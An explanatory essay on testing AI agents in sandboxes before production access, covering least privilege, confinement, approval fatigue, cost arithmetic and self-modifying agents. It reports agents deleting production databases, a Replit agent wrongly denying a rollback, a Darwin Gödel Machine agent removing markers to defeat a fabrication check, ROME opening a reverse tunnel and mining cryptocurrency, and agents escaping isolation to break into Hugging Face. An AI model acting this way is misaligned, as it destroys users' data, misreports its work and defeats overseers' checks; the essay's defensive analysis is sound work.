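# Testing AI agents in isolation before giving them access to real systems

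## Agents, privileged access and what a sandbox is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a command or a call to an online service, then the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Because an agent takes actions, its mistakes can delete files, expose private records or cut people off from a service they need. One precaution is to start a new agent in isolation, on machines and accounts that hold nothing of value, and to connect it to real systems only after watching how it behaves. Engineers call this isolated environment a sandbox, but they use the word loosely, and some of what they call sandboxes would not stop an agent from doing lasting harm.

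### One agent, step by step

Suppose a company uses an assistant, here called the firewall assistant, to monitor its network. The assistant reads security logs, which are servers' records of login attempts and connections. It is also allowed to change the rules of the firewall, the device that controls which traffic enters and leaves the network.

An AI agent, as the programmer Simon Willison defines it, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program that the model can request by name. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition and presents the usual loop as an algorithm.

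A monitoring program detects 400 failed logins from a single internet address and sends a report to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness combines the report with the assistant's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a description of each tool, and sends this prompt to the model, which may well run on another company's servers. The model returns text, in this case a structured request to search the logs for that address. The harness parses the request, runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then returns a request to block the address. The harness forwards it to the firewall's management service, which adds the rule, and the harness adds the service's confirmation to the prompt. The model next returns a short report for the staff on call, and the loop ends because this output requests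 no tool. A fixed limit on the number of steps can also end the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text. It has no network connection or password of its own. The log store and the firewall accept requests because software attaches a credential, a key that proves the request comes from an authorised source. What the assistant can do therefore depends on the harness, the credentials and what the outside systems allow anyone holding those credentials to do. The same model could be part of a harmless agent at one company and a dangerous one at another.

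Where an agent's credentials are stored matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account from April 2026, describes an early design in which the harness, the credentials and any code written by the company's model, Claude, shared one container, a walled-off group of processes. An attacker who slipped an instruction into something Claude read (a prompt injection) only had to get it to look in its own environment for the credentials. The attacker could then use them to open new sessions without the old restrictions. Anthropic considered issuing credentials with less access, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Instead, it moved the credentials to a vault outside the container, and a proxy, an intermediary program, now uses them to make calls on the agent's behalf. With this design, the firewall key would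 never enter the environment where the firewall assistant's code runs.

### Privileged access and least privilege

Production means the live systems and data that people depend on. Privileged access is permission to read secrets or to change production, accounts or security settings. The firewall assistant has privileged access because it can change firewall rules, which are security settings, and the company's customers and staff depend on the traffic those rules control.

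The assistant may have privileged access even if it only reads security logs, because they contain staff names, internal addresses and occasionally a password that somebody typed into the username box. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a scheme of access tiers that puts log analysis in the low-risk, read-only tier, well below the tier for credentials, network access and deployment. That seems right for the log of a failed software build, but security logs are more sensitive.

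The standard advice on permissions is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The firewall assistant, for example, might be allowed to search only the logs of internet-facing servers and to add blocking rules that expire after a day, but not to delete rules or create administrators.

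Applying least privilege is worthwhile, but it still leaves the assistant with every permission its job requires, including permission to change the firewall. The assistant could therefore block the wrong range of addresses and take the web shop offline. An untested agent needs a stricter standard that does not grant dangerous permissions just because the job requires them.

### The confinement problem

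Such a standard has roots in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a three-page paper in which the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer running somebody else's program on private data. He thought computer scientists already knew how to keep the program away from the customer's other files. It was harder to stop the program from passing on the data the customer had given it. The program could save the data and hand them over later, encode them in the customer's bill, or vary how heavily it loaded the machine so that another program could read a message from the machine's speed.

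Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed a rule he called transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined.

The word "sandboxing" came twenty years later and described something narrower. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) presented a way to stop faulty add-ons from corrupting the programs that loaded them. The technique rewrote an add-on's compiled code so that it could write or jump only within its own region of memory, which increased running time by about 4% on average. It did not stop the add-on from reading outside that region, although blocking reads was possible with a larger slowdown.

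Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) came closer to the present meaning of "sandbox" in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*. They worried that a malicious document could take over the helper program that a web browser launched to display it. Their system, Janus, intercepted a helper's requests to the operating system and refused any that the policy did not expressly allow. It was meant to confine any damage to the helper's own window, its temporary files and other short-lived objects. But a helper had to draw on the screen, and the display software gave every connected program full access to all the others. A helper that could not touch the user's files could have used the display to attack a program that could, so they gave each helper its own nested display.

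### Reach

A list of an agent's permissions would miss a route like that one. The list matters less than the agent's reach, which is everything the agent can read or change, directly or through another system.

To work out the agent's reach, R, we start with the set A of resources that its own tools and credentials open to it. We add anything else the agent could read or change through those resources, then do the same for each addition until nothing new turns up. If r → s means that access to r provides a way to read or change s, then R is the smallest set that contains A and that, whenever it contains r and r → s, also contains s. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same regress for a user they call O'Hara. Finding out whether O'Hara could access a certain file means checking the file's access list, then whether O'Hara can change that list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it,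 and so on.

For the firewall assistant the exercise might come out like this:

| Resource | What the assistant can do | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Security logs | Read | Search tool |
| Firewall rules | Read and change | Management service |
| Staff chat channel | Post messages | Final report |
| Names, internal addresses, stray passwords | Read | Logs |
| Accounts that those passwords open | Read and change | Logs, plus any tool that can submit a login |
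| Web shop and staff remote access | Cut off or expose | Firewall rules |

The company meant to grant access to the logs, the firewall and the chat channel. The rest came with them.

In practice, people tend to write down A. *Airlock* (2026), by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, describes an experimental system of the same name. The user gives Airlock a list of network endpoints that the agent may contact, a list of file paths that it may read or write, and the credentials it needs, which Airlock keeps outside the agent's environment. Software can enforce lists like these exactly. But a list of endpoints doesn't limit what the agent can reach through a permitted service, and Airlock's guarantees exclude the misuse of a service that the user has authorised. Somebody still has to trace what each permitted service gives the agent access to.

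*SideKernel* (2026), a design for running programming agents on Apple computers, distinguishes a "south" boundary, between the agent and its host machine, from a "north" boundary, between the agent and every other machine. An agent that cannot access any files on its host may still be able to send data out or attack someone else's server.

### The test for a sandbox

Let D be the set of resources that their owners have declared expendable. An environment is a sandbox for a particular agent if technical controls keep the agent's reach inside that set:

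R ⊆ D

One resource in R that is missing from D is enough to fail.

Something is expendable only if its owner can accept its disclosure, corruption and loss. These match the three kinds of violation that Saltzer and Schroeder list: unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and denial of use. A database that its owner could bear to lose but not to see published is not expendable. The owner also has to declare what is expendable before the test, because after an accident it is too easy to decide that the missing data never mattered much.

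A sandbox for the firewall assistant could consist of a software firewall in front of a few empty virtual machines (simulated computers), a store of invented logs, and a key that works only on this firewall. If the assistant blocks all traffic, nobody is cut off. The model's own servers, the proxy that holds the key, and the software that enforces the isolation lie outside D, but the assistant may send them requests. Lampson allowed for this by letting a confined program call a trusted supervisor, a program the customer believes will not help with a leak. If the assistant finds a way to read these outside systems' secrets or alter what they do, they become part of R, and the environment is no longer a sandbox.

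The test counts reading as well as writing, although people fear deletions and outages most, because nobody can make a published customer list secret again, whereas an administrator can restore a deleted rule from a backup. Lampson observed that a leak also generally leaves no sign, while a program that does its job badly produces wrong answers. And an agent that reads a key can then change whatever the key opens, so a boundary that stops only writing may not stop writing for long. The original "sandboxing", the lower-overhead form of the technique by Wahbe and colleagues, would fail the test because it does not stop reading.

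An experiment by Pirch and colleagues shows the reason for counting other systems. They tried 16 attacks on each of four open-source personal assistants, resetting a virtual machine to the same clean state before every test and allowing up to three attempts. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's code, settings and stored credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, which runs without a sandbox by default. NemoClaw, which places the whole agent in a container and filters its network traffic, stopped four. But attacks could still make all four assistants, including NemoClaw, message people they should not have contacted, because the messaging service was a permitted route and everyone on it was within reach.

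Codex had a similar gap by design, at least in January 2026. Bolin explains that its sandbox covered the tool that runs shell commands, while tools from outside servers had to enforce their own limits. If someone had connected a firewall-management tool, the sandbox would not have restricted the changes Codex could make through it.

### Four things that are not sandboxes

Software teams rehearse new versions in a staging environment, a copy of production that they make as lifelike as they can. The easiest way to do this is to reuse parts of production, such as real logs, the same login service or a copied key. Each of these puts something real into R. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) raises a related worry about digital twins, virtual copies that stay linked by data flows to the thing they copy, because the link can give an attacker more to exploit. A staging environment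 can pass the test once someone has cut its links to production and replaced the real data, but it is then a less faithful copy.

A written rule never passes the test, because the test concerns what the agent can do. Suppose the company adds a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to leave the payroll system's firewall rules alone. Pirch and colleagues point out that such text guides the model but enforces nothing, and that later text in the same session can override it. Adding the line does not change R. It may still make an accident less likely, which is a reason to write it.

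Permission prompts are a harder case, because the harness can enforce them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which range from full autonomy to requiring a person's approval for every tool call. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person can judge the need. If the firewall assistant cannot add a rule until an engineer clicks "approve", the prompt is a genuine control. But approval changes the real firewall, so production stays in R, and the protection depends on how carefully the engineer reads each request, even the fortieth of the night. Pirch and colleagues list approval fatigue among the known weaknesses of permission systems, along with users' habit of granting too much. A prompt that covers only firewall changes also leaves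 the assistant free to read the logs without approval.

A regulatory sandbox shares little with the others except the name. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes it as a supervised space where companies test a new product in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI, according to the law firm CMS. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, under which a company can receive temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). A trial in real-world conditions can involve real customers and their data, which no one has declared expendable. A company could join a regulatory sandbox and run the firewall assistant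 on its live network the same day, with the regulator's full knowledge. Singh and colleagues define "AI sandbox" broadly enough to include supervised real-world trials, but they also hold that a regulatory sandbox cannot supply technical validation on its own.

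## Why a new agent should not start with access to production

The company that built the firewall assistant could skip the sandbox and connect it to the live firewall on its first day. That would save several weeks, and quite possibly nothing would go wrong. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how often a new agent fails.
2. Some failures in production are permanent.
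3. Written instructions and human approval do not reliably prevent those failures.
4. Isolation costs less than the losses it averts.

If all of these claims hold, early versions of an agent should run without privileged access. The claim about cost is the most disputable because it depends on numbers that vary between companies.

### An unknown failure rate

An agent's success rate on test tasks does not show how often it will damage live systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this is true even of strong benchmark results, and says there is little evidence on how common such damage is.

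The rate also changes with the wording of the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether programming agents, given harmless tasks, take actions the user never authorised. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios when the prompt included a statement of what the user had authorised, and in 17.1% of the matching scenarios when that statement was removed. Removing it raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model compared. If a company's staff word their requests more loosely than its testers did, the agent may overstep far more often in production than it did in testing.

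A short trial is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent that makes a destructive error in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of completing its first 100 runs without one.

Even an agent's developer can't predict all of its mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user had not intended.

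### Damage that nobody can undo

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, 207 of which describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total loss, 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people seldom publicly report a file they restored in a minute. Secrets were leaked in 17% of the 207 cases, and restoring a backup can't undo a leak.

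*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites irreversible actions on production systems by agents from several vendors, including Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season in October 2026, and the show could not air.

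Irreversible steps are also a normal part of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. Claude classified the calls and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Most were presumably what the user wanted, but 0.8% is one call in 125, and a programming agent can make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

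### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually.

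The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, and according to SaaStr, Replit's system had no way to enforce it. The application also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent therefore had access to production from the start, and rewording the warnings could not have removed that access.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduces. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said that Replit had begun over the weekend to separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes the application, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database are still applied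 to production, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Some older applications shared a database with the applications they were copied from until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

The case is good evidence that written instructions can fail, even when a user repeats them in capitals. It is weaker evidence of why they failed, because the agent's explanation, that it "panicked" after its database queries returned nothing, came from the same model that wrongly ruled out a rollback. The case also does not test human approval. The agent had written instructions not to proceed without it, but the software did not wait for anyone to click a button.

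An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the personal assistant OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta who had told it to wait for her approval. She believed that the agent lost the instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Agents often do this in long sessions because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the prompt during a long session. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because the model never receives the dropped instruction.

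### What approval prompts catch

A permission prompt that the harness enforces is a stronger control, but its effectiveness depends on how carefully the person answering it pays attention. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

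The same post describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing that its users should switch to this reviewer, and the testers were not risking their own code. Engineers guarding their own database would probably do better, but they would have to do much better for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

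*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because reviewers become fatigued. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but after three hundred routine requests, the same person is likely to approve a malicious one too.

People approve actions they shouldn't even when they are fresh. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Twelve of them let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Another group wrote rules in advance and did worse,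 blocking about 40%, because they had mostly chosen the rule "ask" and then said yes when the agent asked.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a request may not contain the information needed to judge the action. For example, when a firewall assistant asks to block a range of addresses, an engineer cannot tell from the prompt that the web shop's payment provider uses one of them.

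Many users avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives an anonymised example of three developers who turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials for production databases, and two of their agents deleted production tables. The company lost nothing because the tables happened to be temporary and the developers planned to rebuild them.

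Sandboxing helps with approval fatigue because the harness doesn't have to ask about actions that the operating system already confines. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a sandbox that limits Claude Code's commands to the project folder and approved network addresses. In the company's internal use, it reduced permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure accidents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that the approach works only if someone configures the sandbox correctly.

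The other common remedy is to have a model approve the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, found that an automatic reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. In Anthropic's March tests, its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. When Anthropic made automatic review the default in August, it still advised people to check high-stakes production changes themselves.

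### What isolation costs and saves

In principle, we can calculate whether isolation is worthwhile, but nobody has good values for the inputs, so all the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the company plans n = 1,000 early runs of the firewall assistant. Each run has a probability p = 0.1% of a destructive error, and each error costs L = $200,000. If the assistant works on the live network, the expected loss is

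n × p × L = 1,000 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $200,000

This is an average. The chance of getting through all 1,000 runs without an error is about 37%, so more than a third of companies that skipped isolation in this position would lose nothing, and they might decide that it would have been a waste of money.

Now suppose that isolation costs C = $60,000 in engineers' time and rented machines, and that it prevents a share e = 90% of the loss, since a sandbox may have a hole in it. Isolation is worthwhile when

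e × n × p × L > C

Here the left side is $180,000, so the company comes out $120,000 ahead. The next table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse the result.

| Assumption | Value used | Isolation stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a destructive error per run | 0.1% | Below 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000 |
| Loss per error | $200,000 | Below about $67,000 |
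| Number of early runs | 1,000 | Below about 333 |
| Share of the loss prevented | 90% | Below 30% |
| Cost of isolation | $60,000 | Above $180,000 |
| Value of real work given up per run | $0 | Above $120 |

The last row is the most likely to change the answer for a useful agent. A programming agent can write code in a sandbox and a person can copy the result out, so little of its work is lost to isolation. The firewall assistant, however, protects nobody while it reads invented logs. If each run on the live network would have saved the staff more than $120 of labour, isolation would cost more than it saved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, makes the general point that more is lost by not deploying agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team.

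The company needs good grounds for believing that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 3,000, even if it doesn't know the exact rate. It has no such grounds for a new agent.

The calculation ignores that a company would probably withdraw the assistant after the first disaster. This would limit the damage to one loss and lower the expected figure to about $126,000, but isolation would still save money. The calculation also leaves out benefits that may outlast the trial. If engineers use the sandbox to find and fix faults in the assistant, halving its error rate over the next 10,000 runs, they avert another $1 million in expected losses. This saving depends on how well sandbox results carry over to real systems.

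Expected loss also treats very different risks as equal. A one-in-100,000 chance per run of losing $20 million has the same expected loss as losing $200 on every run, but the rare error could bankrupt the company, and 1,000 test runs would almost certainly not reveal it. Some losses also fall on people outside the company, such as customers whose records leak, and do not appear in its accounts.

### Objections and replies

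Some faults appear only in real systems. Real logs contain malformed lines, and a real firewall may have rules that somebody added ten years ago and never explained. An agent that handles invented logs perfectly might fail on its first day in production, so passing a sandbox test does not prove that it is safe. The test is still worth running, because without it the agent would meet the same strange rules and would also still have every fault that the test could have exposed.

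The company can also move an agent toward production in stages. Replit, for example, lets users try changes on a temporary, isolated copy of production before publishing them. Such a copy is a reasonable next step for an agent that has behaved well on invented data, though it is not strictly a sandbox because it contains real customers' data.

A different complaint is that narrow permissions stop useful work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or software builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users were inclined to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Isolation can also hinder security monitoring. When Anthropic put its office assistant, Claude Cowork,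 in a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

These drawbacks are real, and they belong in C. But an agent in a sandbox doesn't need narrow permissions if everything within its reach is expendable. The firewall assistant can be a full administrator of the test firewall and run all night without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic provides a container for Claude Code so that it can run unattended. The objection holds for work that requires real data, when that work is valuable and mistakes do little harm.

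The most serious objection to isolation is that backups and human approval may be enough. Lemkin got his data back, and 60% of the cases with a known outcome in the study by Zhong and colleagues were recoverable. In the invented example, if a backup cut the loss per error from $200,000 to $20,000, the expected loss would fall to $20,000, a third of the cost of isolation. If a reviewer caught two-thirds of destructive errors, isolation would only break even. Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share, but Yan's participants, who had only 18 requests to consider, blocked almost 60% of the overreach.

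However, backups are often less useful than expected. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that described a rollback covering database changes, but the agent denied this, and Lemkin nearly didn't try it. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and wiped it. Backups restored only part of the data. People also can't count on being able to step in once a deletion has begun. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) describes a deletion at the company PocketOS that took nine seconds.

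Backups and human approval could still be enough for some agents. The company would need to practise restoring its data, keep the backups out of the agent's reach, and send reviewers only a few requests, each with enough context to judge. The agent would also need to have no access to confidential data, because restoring a backup cannot undo a leak. The firewall assistant does not meet this last condition because it reads security logs, which contain confidential data.

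## Why an agent that changes itself needs testing again

Suppose the firewall assistant passes a month of sandbox tests. It saves notes about what worked, both during the tests and after them, so by the time the company connects it to the live firewall, it is using notes it was never tested with. The assistant is a self-improving agent, one that changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights to perform better. Each change makes it slightly different from the agent the company tested.

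### Four kinds of self-change

Engineers usually undo an agent's work in a sandbox by deleting the virtual machine and starting a new one from a saved image. This reset undoes only the changes inside that machine.

| What changes | Example | What survives a reset | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | A note that blocking whole address ranges works well | Notes in a store outside the machine | Anyone who can open the store |
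| Tools | A script that finds and blocks an attacker in one step | Scripts in a shared library | A programmer |
| Harness code | A new way of summarising long sessions | Code saved to a repository | A programmer, by comparing versions |
| Model weights | Training that makes quick blocking more likely | Everything, because the weights are on the model's servers | Nobody, except by testing behaviour |

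Notes are easy to misjudge, even though they are easy to read. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from 2026, uses the term "memory misevolution" for drift that begins when an agent saves its successful runs and later retrieves similar ones as a guide. In the sandbox, blocking a whole range of addresses might end every simulated attack quickly and do no harm, because the simulated network has no customers to cut off. An engineer who read the assistant's note about this would find nothing false in it. But if the assistant followed the same note on the live network, it could take the web shop offline.

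Tools can cause a similar problem. An early, flawed tool may stay in the library, and the agent may later use it for more sensitive work. Some agents also change their tools during a task, so they are slightly different by the time they finish. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while it fixes software.

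Changes to harness code need especially careful review because the harness often enforces permission prompts and step limits. A programmer can compare two versions line by line, but this gets tedious after the agent has made fifty edits.

Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine a model's output. Training software, rather than the agent itself, usually adjusts them, using records of the agent's runs. An engineer who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore the old model exactly, but comparing the old and new weights reveals very little about how the model's behaviour has changed. A company that rents its model usually can't see the weights.

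### A test result applies to one version

Version k is the assistant after k changes, and pₖ is the probability that it makes a destructive error in a run. Testing version k gives an estimate of pₖ. The company can use that estimate for version k + 1 only if it has some reason to believe that the latest change did not affect the error rate.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) shows how much an agent's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay the same. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accumulated memory while solving ordinary programming problems, and its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code, fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. In a separate setup, software optimised the agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Both results come from one fairly old model, and newer ones may hold up better, but anyone who relied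 on the original refusal rates would have greatly overestimated how often the changed agent refused.

Combining the test runs of many versions doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example of the firewall assistant, isolation was worth its cost unless the error rate was below 1 in 3,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the company would need about 9,000 runs without a destructive error. If it spread those runs over 90 versions, with 100 runs each, it would learn something about the average version but little about version 90, the one it wants to use.

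The results are even less reliable if the company uses them to choose a version. Suppose that 1% of new versions exploit a flaw in the test and get full marks without doing the work, and that no honest version gets full marks. A version chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of these. If the company generates 80 versions independently and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it has kept a cheat is

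1 − (1 − 0.01)⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

With 150 versions, it is 78%. This can happen without any version intending to cheat, as long as the company tries many versions and trusts the score.

Updates to any program raise largely the same problem. A new version of a web browser isn't the program that passed last month's tests, so its developers run the tests again. Much of the remedy for agents that change themselves is the same ordinary engineering. Even an agent that never alters itself needs retesting when the supplier replaces its model.

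Self-change is harder to manage than ordinary updates for two reasons. First, a programmer normally writes an update for a stated purpose, and a colleague can check the code against it. An automated search keeps whatever scores best, so a reviewer has only the score to check the change against. Second, ordinary updates tend to arrive as releases, which prompt somebody to rerun the tests. The firewall assistant can change at any hour by saving a note, with no release to prompt a retest.

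### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. With such a proof, assurance about one version would carry over to the next, but nobody can produce one for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test score.

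The system starts with one programming agent, built around a model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The system then tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, since a later improvement may build on them. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

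After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of these gains were probably real improvement, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it. The starting agent scored about half that.

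The researchers ran all the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, recorded every code change, and did not deploy the agents. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but an agent did defeat one of their checks.

The check concerned a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. Sakana AI took part in the project, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes a fake log in which all the agent's software tests had passed. The log became part of the agent's prompt, and the agent later proceeded as if the tests had run.

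Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce these fabrications. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool, and the check searched for the same markers in the model's plain text, where they would indicate faked tool use. One agent, node 96, legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2. Another, node 114, got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the check no longer detected the fabrications.

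The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents that were modifying themselves, and report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But the check still depended on markers produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit. A person found the problem by reading the record of changes. The case also shows that a sandbox can contain an agent while the test inside it gives a false result.

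*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the system so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Some of the resulting agents gained persistent memory and performance tracking, which the initial agent lacked. A company that lets its agent edit only code may therefore end up with an agent that also has a memory. In the main experiments, the evaluation method and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

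### Changes during training

The agents in these experiments kept the same weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each adjustment produces a new version of the model, so a long training run produces many versions.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for programming agents, in this way. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the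 training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions that caused the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened a reverse tunnel to an outside address. A reverse tunnel is a connection started from inside a network that lets someone outside send commands in, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or needed to complete them.

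The logs are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but it is less clear why it did. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of training, yet it does not explain how mining would have earned the model a higher score or say how many episodes there were. The account does show that the team's normal measures of training progress did not reveal the problem, and that the first warning came from a firewall outside the training system.

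The team then assembled examples of unsafe situations, built a system to plant similar temptations in ordinary tasks, and produced examples of safe behaviour for further training. That training would change the weights again, so the retrained model would also need testing.

OpenAI has published more direct evidence that training can reward unsafe behaviour. In July 2026, agents in its security tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August report on the incident describes a review of how the models involved had behaved during training. One agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, obtained administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. The grader gave it a positive reward.

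The task was faulty, which is common in large training runs. When the intended method does not work, only unintended methods can earn the reward, and training makes them more likely in future. OpenAI found that this out-of-bounds probing and cheating on tasks both increased over part of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share.

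Rewards may not have been the only cause of the increase. A model that is getting better at programming will also find more ways around an obstacle, even if it is no more inclined to look for them. Under either explanation, the later version is more dangerous than the early version a company tested.

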